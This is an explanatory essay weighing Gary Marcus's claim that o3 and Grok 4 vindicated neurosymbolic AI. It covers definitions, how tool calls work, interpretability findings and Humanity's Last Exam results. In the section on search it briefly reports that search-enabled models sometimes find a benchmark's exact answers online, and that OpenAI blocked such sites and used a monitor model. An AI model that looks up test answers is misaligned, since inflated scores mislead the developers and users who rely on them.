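# Gary Marcus's claim that o3 and Grok 4 vindicated neurosymbolic AI

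## The dispute over symbols in AI and the argument of Marcus's post

Neurosymbolic AI is any system that combines a neural network with a symbolic system. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts using data, rather than on hand-written rules. A symbolic system applies explicit rules to explicit symbols and variables, as ordinary computer code, logic and databases do. Researchers disagree about how closely the two must be combined to count as neurosymbolic.

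In July 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the large AI companies, published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* on his Substack newsletter. Marcus claimed that OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, did markedly better with symbolic tools such as a Python interpreter, and that the two companies had thereby unintentionally confirmed what he had argued for thirty years. He was trying to settle a dispute that began long before either company was founded.

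### Two traditions

*Deep Learning for AI* (2021), by Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, divides the field into two paradigms. In the "logic-inspired" paradigm, sequential reasoning is the essence of intelligence, and people design both the symbolic expressions and the rules of inference that operate on them. In the "brain-inspired" paradigm, the essence is learning representations from data, and people design only the rule for changing a network's connections. All three belong firmly to the brain-inspired side, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

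An explicit rule over variables holds for every value, including values nobody has tried, which is why people trust a spreadsheet to add numbers it has never added before. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that symbolic solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, far beyond any human, and that a symbolic layer can check a model's outputs against a formal specification. But somebody has to write the rules. Browning and LeCun (2022), in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, note that this is easy for arithmetic but not for vague everyday concepts, a problem long known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". The largest attempt was Cyc, which Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to put common sense into logical form. It took thousands of person-years, and even Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*,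 grants that the results have not been compelling. Exact symbolic computation can also require too much computing power to be practical.

Neural networks do well where rules are hard to write. In Browning and LeCun's example, a network trained on enough pictures of chairs places them near one another in an internal space and classifies a new object by its distance from that cluster, so nobody has to define a chair. But a network's answers are approximate, and they tend to get less accurate as cases differ more from the training data. The same worry applies to large language models (LLMs), the basis of chatbots and coding agents, because they are neural networks that learn by predicting text.

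### What Marcus asked for

In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that a mind, or a machine meant to match one, needs three things from the symbolic tradition. He restates them in the 2025 post.

One is operations over variables. In the equation y = 3x + 2, x can take any value, and setting it to 3 gives 11. In 1997 Marcus trained small three-layer networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. Marcus (2018) reports in *Deep Learning* that the networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, they returned 14, or 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. A person sees the rule "copy the input" after a few examples, and a one-line program with a variable works for any number. Marcus and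 colleagues also found, in 1999, that seven-month-old infants could pick up a pattern such as "la ta ta" and recognise it in syllables they had never heard. He took this as evidence that people have something like variables from very early on.

He also asked for structured representations. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" contain the same words but mean different things, so a system must represent who does what to whom, and the meaning of the whole must follow from the parts and their arrangement. His opponents admit such failures. Browning and LeCun mention that the image generator DALL-E, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, sometimes produced a pink beagle or a squirrel in the harness.

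The remaining requirement is records that distinguish individuals from kinds, as a database entry for one person keeps that person's properties separate from facts about people in general. Marcus says he warned in 2001 that networks without such records would overgeneralise, and he sees language models' hallucinations as the same fault. In an example from his 2020 paper, Google's chatbot Meena named Avenged Sevenfold as its favourite band and, in its next answer, as its least favourite. Each reply was fluent, but Meena had no lasting record of the preferences it had stated.

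None of this was a proposal to abandon neural networks, although his critics often took it for one. In 2018, after listing ten weaknesses of deep learning, Marcus called it "one tool among many" and suggested joining it, for perception, to symbolic systems, for inference and abstraction. The paper of 2020 turned the suggestion into a four-part programme:

- hybrid architectures that combine large-scale learning with symbol manipulation
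- large stores of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal
- mechanisms for reasoning over that knowledge
- cognitive models, meaning internal records of the things in a situation and their relations, which the system updates as events unfold

Marcus said explicitly that a hybrid architecture was necessary but not sufficient for robust intelligence. He also used the word "hybrid" broadly, applying it to Google Search, to the Go program AlphaGo, which pairs neural networks with a search tree, and to OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. OpenAI's paper on the robot hand never used the words "hybrid" or "symbolic", but a classical algorithm planned the moves. So the idea that engineers could build a neurosymbolic system without saying so, or even noticing, predates the post about o3 by five years.

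*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, made Marcus notorious. It disputed the belief that scale would be enough. Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models improved predictably with more data, and many people thought these "scaling laws" would lead to general intelligence. Marcus replied that the laws measured how well models predicted words, not how well they understood them, and that the pattern might stop holding, as Moore's law of computer chips arguably had. He cited early reports that larger models were not improving in the same way on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued for hybrids, on the grounds that much human knowledge exists only in symbolic form, that deep learning struggled even with arithmetic, that symbols are better suited to databases, part–whole relations and formal verification, and that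 networks are black boxes. His main example was the NetHack Challenge of 2021, a contest to play a dungeon game whose map is new every time, in which a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep-learning entries three to one.

### What Hinton and LeCun said against it

Hinton had once been friendlier to the idea. In 1990 he edited a journal issue on connectionist symbol processing, which tried to bring the two traditions together. By 2015 he had changed his mind. In a Stanford talk called "Aetherial Symbols", he compared the belief in symbols to the old belief that light needs a "luminiferous aether" to travel through. He later told an audience of political leaders that investing in hybrids was like investing in petrol engines in the age of the electric car. The source for both remarks is Marcus, who opposed Hinton in this dispute, and his accounts of the second differ. In Nautilus he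 describes the audience as a gathering of European Union leaders, but in the 2025 post he says it was the G7 in 2018.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton ended their 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature* with a call to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors", a line Marcus quotes in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. Their position had not softened by 2021, when The Next Web reported in *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* that the three expected neural networks to overcome their shortcomings without symbolic help.

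According to Marcus (July 2025), LeCun called the 2018 paper "mostly wrong", and he answered the 2022 essay with a joke that cars with AI-powered driving assistance were not hitting walls either. He made a fuller argument in an essay with Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI. Browning and LeCun agree that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but they deny that engineers have to build the ability in. In their view, people acquired symbols late, as a cultural invention for coordinating with one another, and each child learns to use them. A network could likewise learn from examples. They judge a machine by whether it uses symbols correctly, whatever happens inside it. They argue that a hand-made symbolic module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck and might rule out the unexpected solutions that make deep learning valuable. They also note that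 researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s without finding a sure solution. They do not want that work to stop, and they concede that scaling up alone will not produce human-like intelligence.

Another objection is technical. Neural networks learn by many small adjustments, which require smooth, differentiable functions, and a module that manipulates discrete symbols is not differentiable. This is probably why LeCun, as Scientific American reports, calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Marra and colleagues list this objection among common misconceptions. They explain that training needs gradients for the network's own weights, and that several methods obtain them while treating the symbolic solver as a black box.

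Replying in Noema, Marcus called the Browning and LeCun essay a "monumental concession" because it treated symbol manipulation as necessary for AI. Neither side had changed its position on whether to build symbol manipulation in or let the network learn it.

### Three kinds of scaling

The word "scale" had one meaning in 2022 and at least three by 2025, and much of the later argument depends on which one a person means.

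Pretraining scaling means training larger models to predict more text, using more computing power. Kaplan's scaling laws describe this with power laws, so each further cut of a given percentage in prediction error requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. The laws therefore implied from the start that each such cut would take more computing power than the last.

Reinforcement learning (RL) scaling means using more computing power to train a model by rewarding correct answers. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Companies use this method to produce reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

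Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, with its weights fixed. The model may reason for longer, or make several attempts in parallel, from which a vote or a selection rule picks one.

A developer can increase any of these without increasing the others, so a plateau in pretraining does not by itself imply a plateau in the rest. In tool use, which is separate from these, the model writes code, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output and continues.

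The post does not separate the three systematically. Marcus (July 2025) says that his 2022 essay was about scaling "as it was then defined", meaning pretraining data and computing power. He also says that test-time compute seems to draw on classic symbolic techniques for iterating and combining results.

### The argument of July 2025

The post appeared about 13 July 2025, a few nights after xAI launched Grok 4. By 15 July, the database vendor Franz Inc. was citing it in a marketing piece, *Neuro-Symbolic AI’s Moment Has Arrived* (2025). Much of the essay is history and grievance, but its argument can be set out in a few steps.

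1. Pretraining scaling has met diminishing returns. Marcus says that the faults he named in 2022, hallucination, misalignment and bad reasoning, are all still there. He cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in November 2024 that several models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling", and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, who soon afterwards acknowledged a debate about whether scaling had hit a wall. His main exhibit is xAI's own launch chart for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, where he reads the scores without tools as levelling off.

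2. Models do better with symbolic tools than without them. Researchers at Apple had made language models solve puzzles without writing code, and the models broke down on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, at eight rings. Another group let models such as o3 write code and got much better results. Marcus tried crossword grids himself. ChatGPT, apparently working without an interpreter, reported "REACT" for a column that actually read "RCRCT", while o3 with code built proper grids quickly. The results that "seal the deal", in his words, are the higher scores with tools on the Grok 4 chart.

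3. A model with such a tool is neurosymbolic. For this Marcus relies on the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who had written that an LLM combined with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, by universally accepted definitions. On this reckoning GPT-2 was a pure language model, and o3 is not one when it calls Python. Marcus adds that reasoning models borrow search from classical AI, and that companies probably train on data generated by symbolic rules, although only the Chinese company DeepSeek had openly said so.

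4. Therefore neurosymbolic AI is vindicated, and money spent on scale alone is misdirected. Marcus concludes that much recent improvement probably came from better use of tools, and that huge investments such as Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, likely rest on a mistaken idea of what drives progress.

The word "accidentally" in the title is aimed at Hinton. According to Marcus, Hinton had said at the G7 that recent progress came from sucking in data and "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus answers that a Python interpreter is such a program, because developers built the ability in rather than waiting for the network to learn it. He thinks this settles the dispute over symbols in his favor, and that Hinton's influence probably delayed such tools by years.

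Marcus admits that nobody knows for sure why the companies did not announce that they had gone neurosymbolic, but he guesses that the reason was money. In his account, investors like to hear that scale is enough, because then capital is the one thing a company needs, and a company that admitted its dependence on symbolic tools would undermine that claim. He also believes that Hinton had made "neurosymbolic" a dirty word in the field, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were doing more of this work than they let on. He had already raised the suspicion about stigma in the 2020 paper, where he quoted a young researcher at a prominent deep-learning laboratory who had wanted for two years to write about symbolic AI but had held back for fear of harming a future career.

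Marcus (July 2025) claims vindication but concedes a fair amount. He repeats his 2020 position that symbols are likely to be necessary but not sufficient. He doubts that attaching an interpreter to a language model is the right design, agrees with the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss that the parts need far closer integration, and suspects that it may be a mistake to keep a language model at the core at all. He points out that the model still has to write the code, and that it writes good code mostly when the problem resembles its training examples. He also notes that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. There was still no systematic solution for symbol grounding, which means tying symbols to the things they stand for, or for building cognitive models on the fly. He compares progress toward artificial general intelligence to a hiker who has come impressively far across a mountain range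 but is nowhere near the highest peak.

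## Whether a language model that runs code is neurosymbolic

Marcus's argument depends on counting a language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic. If the label does not fit, higher scores with Python show that Python is useful but provide little evidence for what he has argued since 2001. Whether it fits depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on what happens when a model runs code.

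### One tool call, step by step

Take the failed crossword from the post. Its rows are START, TRACE, ACORN, REACT and TENTS, and ChatGPT reported the fourth column as REACT. Suppose a user asks a model with an interpreter to check the columns. The model might write this:

```
rows = ["START", "TRACE", "ACORN", "REACT", "TENTS"]
for column in zip(*rows):
    print("".join(column))
```

1. The network writes the program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token. This step is neural.
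2. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, recognises a tool call, pauses the model and passes the code to the interpreter. This step is symbolic.
3. The interpreter takes the first letter of every row, then the second, and so on, and prints START, TRCEE, AAOAN, RCRCT and TENTS. This step is symbolic and exact, and the same code would work for any five words of equal length.
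4. The harness adds the five lines of output to the text in front of the model. This is symbolic too.
5. The network processes that text like any other and continues. It may answer that three of the columns are not words, or write a second program that searches a word list for a better grid. This step is neural again.

The interpreter guarantees only that the program runs as written. If the network had miscopied ACORN as ACRON, Python would have printed the columns of the wrong grid without raising an error. The choice to check the grid and the judgment that RCRCT is a problem also come from the network, and the interpreter does only the exact computation between those two steps.

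### Broad and narrow definitions

Marcus relies on Chollet's broad definition, under which adding a code interpreter is enough to make a model neurosymbolic. Contrary to Chollet's claim, that definition is not universally accepted. De Smet and De Raedt complained in *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025), published in the same month as the post, that the field had no generally accepted formal definition. According to Sarker, Zhou and colleagues in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), even the word "symbolic" refers broadly to any approach based on explicit symbol manipulation but is often used more narrowly for methods based on formal logic. Python is symbolic in the broad sense, but not obviously in the narrow one.

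The computer scientist Henry Kautz offered a way to sort the field in a 2020 lecture to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). His five categories differ in how the parts fit together:

- Symbols go in and come out, but all the processing between them is neural.
- A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as AlphaGo's tree search does to evaluate positions.
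- Training compiles symbolic rules into a network, for example by generating practice problems from the rules.
- A network turns raw input, such as a picture, into symbols and hands them to a symbolic reasoner.
- A symbolic reasoning engine sits inside a neural system, which calls on it when a problem needs deliberate thought.

*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Kautz called the first of these categories the "standard operating procedure" for symbolic inputs and outputs. It covers every language model, including GPT-2, which Marcus gives as an example of a system that is not neurosymbolic. A model that calls Python belongs somewhere around the last two categories, and training on rule-generated data, which Marcus suspects most companies do, belongs to the third. Almost everything in the field therefore counts as neurosymbolic on some reading, so the important question is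 which kind of combination a system uses.

Luc De Raedt, one of the two people behind the 2025 definition, has a much stricter view. His abstract in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) gives the formula "Neurosymbolic AI = Logic + Probability + Neural Networks". A standard example in this tradition is adding two handwritten digits. A network looks at each image and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The probability that the digits add up to 3 is then

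P(sum = 3) = P₁(0)P₂(3) + P₁(1)P₂(2) + P₁(2)P₂(1) + P₁(3)P₂(0).

Logic selects the pairs that add up to 3, and the network's beliefs supply the weights. Because the formula is differentiable, the error passes back through the logic, so a developer can train the network on sums alone, without labelling individual digits. In the crossword example, the interpreter runs one program and returns one result. It does not weigh the other programs the network might have written or pass an error back to train the network. By De Raedt's formula, o3 with Python would probably not qualify.

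Marcus has since come close to admitting that the matter is open. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a paper for the AAAI conference, describe the field as a "broad church" and count code interpreters in language-model systems as one neuro-symbolic approach. But in a footnote they say it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, and that they "gloss over the point". A SAT solver is a program that works out whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula. The difference is a real one. The solver does the reasoning itself, and its method is correct for every formula. A Python interpreter carries out whatever reasoning the network has put into the program, good or bad. (The gap closes when the network writes a program that calls a solver, which it can do.)

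The broad definition of "neurosymbolic" is common and acceptable, but meeting it doesn't show that o3 has what Marcus said a mind needs.

### What the interpreter supplies

A better test is whether the system has what Marcus called for in 2001: operations over variables, structured representations, and records that distinguish individuals from kinds.

The interpreter supplies operations over variables. In the program above, `column` stands for any column of letters, and the identity function that Marcus's small networks failed to learn in 1997 takes one line of Python. But adding an interpreter doesn't change the network that writes the code. If the network answers without calling Python, as ChatGPT apparently did with the crossword, the answer comes from the weights alone.

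Structured representations are a harder case. Once a program contains `rides(horse, astronaut)`, Python keeps it distinct from `rides(astronaut, horse)`, but the network must first translate the sentence into the program. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a feature that Nature first published in November 2025, describes how this can fail. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat reported on a trial in which GPT-3 had to translate into Cyc's logical language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. Newer models are much better at formal languages than GPT-3, but the translation is still a neural step, and an interpreter can't detect that a valid program misrepresents the original sentence.

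The interpreter helps least with records of individuals. A model can write a program that stores facts about a person and looks them up later, but nothing requires it to, and most of what it can state about people still comes from its weights. Marcus points out that o3 hallucinated more than o1, which is what one would expect if the requirement for such records were still unmet.

It is also unclear whether the symbolic abilities belong to the model or to the tools it uses. *The Algebraic Mind* was about what goes on inside a mind, and using a spreadsheet does not give a person a different kind of brain. Browning and LeCun hold that people learn to use symbol systems their culture provides. Their view describes a model calling Python at least as well as Marcus's does.

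### Built in or learned

Marcus would answer that the companies gave the models Python. He writes in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that they are "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". The companies' own accounts, both public before Marcus wrote, at least partly contradict this. When OpenAI (2025) announced o3 in April, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model how and when to use tools. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) likewise says that the company used reinforcement learning to train the model to use tools such as a code interpreter and web browsing, and that Grok 4 chooses its own search queries.

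Neither announcement gives the algorithm, but the textbook version of reinforcement learning extends easily to tools. Some of the model's attempts at a problem include calls to Python. If an attempt earns a reward R, training changes the weights θ according to

Δθ ∝ R · ∇ Σₜ log p(yₜ | everything before yₜ),

where each yₜ is a token that the model itself wrote. Tokens in well-rewarded attempts become more likely, including the ones that opened a tool call and the ones that made up the program. The interpreter's output enters only as part of "everything before", so nobody has to differentiate Python. This takes care of the complaint that discrete symbols and gradient learning do not mix, at least for tools outside the network. And nobody has to write a rule like "use code for crosswords".

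People built the interpreter and connected it to the model, and the model learned when to call it, what to write and what to do with the result. Marcus is right that people added Python but wrong about the skill of using it. His dispute with his opponents is about that skill, since LeCun never denied that networks could learn to handle symbols.

The distinction also determines how tool use bears on the "bitter lesson". In a 2019 essay of that name, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods relying on search, learning and a great deal of computation keep beating researchers' attempts to give machines human insights about the world. Sutton thus favors search, a classic symbolic technique, although people often cite the essay against symbolic AI. He objects to building in knowledge by hand, as Cyc does with its more than 25 million axioms. A Python interpreter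 is a general tool that contains no knowledge of crosswords, and a model that learns by trial and error how to use it follows Sutton's advice fairly closely.

"The bitter lesson still applies to today's AI," Sutton told Nature, and "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Scientific American places this beside LeCun's "incompatible" remark. LeCun's remark is hard to defend in the case of tool use, for the reason just given. Sutton objects to manual crafting, and his objection applies much more to the designs Marcus would prefer, with their stores of knowledge and explicit cognitive models, than to o3.

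There is also evidence against Sutton. The best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of moves. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained at MIT, used a network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about how they were arranged. By her account, a pure network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth of that number and still reached 92% with 1% of it. The task was narrow, though, and people already knew which relations mattered. The feature also reports that the AAAI asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought that a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary. This supports Marcus, but the survey was about the future. A member could give that answer and still think, roughly as Marcus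 does, that adding Python to a language model is far from enough.

### The motte-and-bailey objection

When the post appeared, a reader on a programmers' forum accused Marcus of a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim and then, when challenged, retreating to a modest one that is easy to defend. The reader argued that Marcus had spent years saying language models were the wrong approach, and was now pretending he had only ever meant that they should be able to run code.

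Others answered with the "one tool among many" passage from his 2018 paper. The reader accepted the correction, and rightly.

The objection holds up better when it concerns the sort of hybrid Marcus asked for. His four-part programme of 2020 demanded far more than a tool for running code. He holds language models to that standard when he criticises them, but accepts a Python interpreter as enough when he claims vindication. AlphaGo already met this weaker standard in 2016, so by that measure he was vindicated six years before he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall.

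Marcus can reply that some of his opponents, Hinton above all, rejected even the weak claim. A model that does better with a program inside is evidence against Hinton's view, but not against that of Browning and LeCun, who objected only to building the symbols in.

### Whether hostility delayed the tools

Marcus also claims that Hinton's hostility to symbols probably delayed tools like the code interpreter by years, but the dates do not fit this well. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and Codex, a descendant that could write usable Python, in 2021. Also in 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT project trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web search engine, a tool that Marcus had classed as a hybrid. In Program-Aided Language models (PAL), from 2022, a language model turns a word problem into Python, an interpreter runs it, and the answer comes back as text. In early 2023 Meta published Toolformer, a model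 that learned from its own text when to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. ChatGPT's code interpreter came out the same year.

About a year passed between the first model that wrote decent code and a research system that ran the code to solve problems, and about two years passed before ordinary users had a product. A delay of years is therefore unlikely. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and his opinions did not stop the company from building such tools. Before Codex, models wrote very little code worth running in an interpreter, and Codex was possible mostly because of the large-scale pretraining that Marcus was arguing against.

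Marcus's own writing from the time suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the obstacle was technical. In 2023 he and Ernest Davis published an essay arguing that getting GPT to work with external tools was harder than people thought. As Belle and Marcus summarise it, the models lacked the common sense to turn word problems into calculations and did not reliably understand how to use the tools.

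Marcus may still be right about the broader claim that other kinds of hybrid would exist by now if money and talent had gone elsewhere. The history of tool use doesn't show whether that is true. Academic interest in neurosymbolic AI did continue, since the number of papers on it began to climb steeply in about 2021.

### Symbols that networks learn by themselves

Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, has cast doubt on the assumption made so far that the network is the part without symbols.

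*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, completes abstract patterns. The researchers gave the model sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed an ABA or ABB pattern, like the "la ta ta" sequences Marcus had tested on infants. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. The researchers traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Heads in early layers replace each token with something like a variable, A or B, according to which tokens match. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next. Later heads look up the token that the variable stands for in the current sequence.

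To check this, the team took two prompts in which the same token played different roles and copied internal activity from one to the other. The model's answers shifted as the theory predicted. When the team disabled the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero, whereas in a control condition they had to disable almost all the heads to get that effect. The variables still kept some trace of the particular token, and the causal tests used only a few dozen prompts on a very simple task.

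That is roughly the first of Marcus's requirements. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, bear on structured representations. If a network represented a sentence by adding up vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. They propose that networks instead combine each word, or filler f, with its position in the structure, or role r, and add up the results:

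E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch and shift the total. The team fitted this equation to the internal representations of seven language models, and it approximated them closely. They could also edit a model's representation of a sentence. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" to the other noun, and the model then behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer. Such edits worked about 90% of the time in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

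Neither study shows why these structures appear. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and measured how often swapping the internal "A" for the internal "B" flipped the answer. The swap almost never flipped the answer with 200 training examples and always did with 100,000. It flipped the answer 0% of the time with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and close to 100% of the time with 500 or more. The architecture hardly mattered, and even a plain multilayer network with no attention reached 100%.

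One of their tests resembles Marcus's 1997 experiment, in which the last digit was always 0 in training. Some tokens appeared in training only as A and others only as B, and the researchers then swapped them. Networks trained entirely on such restricted tokens failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, much as his had, but generalised perfectly with 10,000. This suggests that his networks may have failed because their training data wasn't varied enough, and not because networks of that type cannot learn a rule. However, the new networks are far larger, and the tasks differ.

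Li and Webb also found that networks could learn to tie an attribute to an individual, so that they predict "tall" after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". But this binding holds only within the current text, and Marcus wanted a lasting record.

Yang and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that networks need innate symbolic machinery, which they attribute to Marcus's 2001 book among others, but support the older claim that human-like reasoning requires some kind of symbol processing. That seems right, and it favours LeCun on the point that still separates him from Marcus. However, in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks show these abilities only after training on data produced by symbolic systems, such as computer code, mathematics and language. Symbols may therefore be indispensable in the training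 data even if nobody builds them into the machine. Learned symbols are also approximate. McCoy and colleagues think that networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them, and note that networks with compositional representations have often done badly on new combinations, such as when a noun they have seen only as a subject appears as an object.

A network that tracks variables correctly nine times in ten will still get a long calculation wrong, because the errors accumulate. That is a good reason to let it run Python, even if it has learned symbols of its own.

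## Whether the 2025 results show that tools mattered more than scale

Marcus wrote that much recent improvement in language models was probably coming from better use of symbolic tools "rather than scaling". His main evidence was a chart from the Grok 4 launch and some experiments with the Tower of Hanoi. Few people dispute that language models do better on some problems when they can run code, and these results show that tools sometimes help a great deal. But the results don't show that tools helped more than scale, and some of the same numbers suggest that scale helped more.

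### The Grok 4 chart

The chart plots the model's single-attempt accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) against computing power. xAI labels the three sets of points "No tool", "With tool" and "TTC", for test-time compute. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, nearly 1,000 experts wrote the exam, which ranges from the classics to quantum chemistry and includes some questions with images. The chart leaves out the image questions.

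Marcus called the graph "without question one of the most vindicating things I have ever seen". He concluded that adding computing power alone was bringing diminishing returns, because the points without tools level off well short of a perfect score. He also argued that symbolic tools "dramatically" improve performance, since the points with tools lie far above the others.

The scores on the full exam, images included, allow a comparison with other companies' models. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter gives them in *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*:

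| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | about 21% | 24.9% | about 3.9 |

Without tools, the three models score within five points of one another, but Grok 4 gains more than three times as much from tools as o3 does. Python works the same way for both models, so the interpreter alone can't explain the difference. Grok 4 may have had more practice with tools, since xAI spent a very large amount of computing power on reinforcement learning (RL). If so, its larger gain is partly a result of scale. But OpenAI trained o3 in the same general way. The companies also used different search engines and different rules about what a model could look up, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

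One result is awkward for Marcus, because Grok 4 without tools scored slightly higher on the exam than o3 with them. When the exam came out in January 2025, the leading models scored below 10%. Six months later, the best score without tools was about 25%. That gain of at least 15 points is larger than the 13 points that tools added to Grok 4's score.

xAI also tested Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their work. It scored 44.4% on the full exam and 50.7% on the text-only questions. (xAI's boast that it was the first model to reach 50% is true only of the text-only questions.) Outlets disagree about whether the 44.4% was with tools. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter says it was without them, while Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* says it was with them. Beebom is right, because xAI's own chart of full-exam scores has the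 heading "with Python and Internet tools". The 5.8 points between Grok 4 with tools and Grok 4 Heavy therefore come from more computation at the time of answering, and not from a new tool.

Marcus would attribute some of those points to symbols too. But if making more attempts and combining them counts as symbolic, then so does one of the main ways of scaling a model, and it no longer makes sense to ask whether tools or scale mattered more.

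All of xAI's figures came from its own testing, and Scientific American noted at the time that they had not yet appeared on the exam's leaderboard.

### Search is not the same as symbolic computation

Marcus attributed the upper points on the chart to "symbolic tools", but the tools were Python and the internet. Tools may help a model answer questions about both a molecule's energy levels and an obscure inscription, though for different reasons. The model can compute the energy levels in Python. For the inscription, it needs to find a page that explains it and then read that page, which is something neural networks are good at.

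A search engine contains a lot of ordinary code, but it mostly gives the model more text. That does little to support Marcus's argument about variables and rules, and it seems similar to what pretraining provides, only later and more selectively. xAI did not publish an HLE score with Python alone, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the 13.2 points came from computation.

A model that can search the web also sometimes finds exact answers there, as OpenAI admits in a footnote to the o3 announcement. The company blocked sites where it had seen this happen, had another model monitor every attempt, and marked suspicious attempts as wrong. xAI mentions no such precautions in its announcement. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, which may inflate scores. Answers found online could account for part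 of Grok 4's lead over o3 with tools, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

### What the flattening curve measures

Marcus called the points without tools on xAI's chart "a strong test of the pure scaling hypothesis". The hypothesis he attacked in 2022 was about pretraining, which xAI says it scaled up for the previous model, Grok 3. For Grok 4, the company says it used a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much computing power as before. The chart, titled "Performance over training", therefore provides little evidence about what a larger pretraining run would have done.

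The shape of the curve is also hard to interpret. Marcus admits that the units on the horizontal axis are unclear, and they matter a great deal. Suppose that accuracy rises by five points with every tenfold increase in computing power C:

accuracy = 10 + 5 log₁₀ C

The model scores 10% with one unit of computing power, 15% with 10, 20% with 100 and 25% with 1,000. If each tenfold increase in computing power takes up the same width on the horizontal axis, these points form a straight line. If each unit takes up the same width, the curve shoots up at the left edge and then looks almost flat, because the rise from 20% to 25% takes up nine-tenths of the axis. Scaling laws have always implied diminishing returns per unit of computing power. Only a curve that flattened on the tenfold axis would show that something had gone wrong.

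xAI itself reported "smooth performance gains" over the run. The company was selling a product, and a smooth curve can still flatten, so this doesn't refute Marcus.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, offers better evidence for Marcus's pessimism about scaling. Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare reinforcement learning (RL) training with longer reasoning at the time of answering. He found that a gain which takes 100 times as much computing power at answering time typically takes 10,000 times as much in RL training. OpenAI had said that RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, which can be true even if each improvement takes a great deal of computing power. Ord concludes that RL training could grow so fast only because it started from a very low base, and that such increases will soon be impractical.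 But he expects longer reasoning, which is another kind of scaling, to drive future gains.

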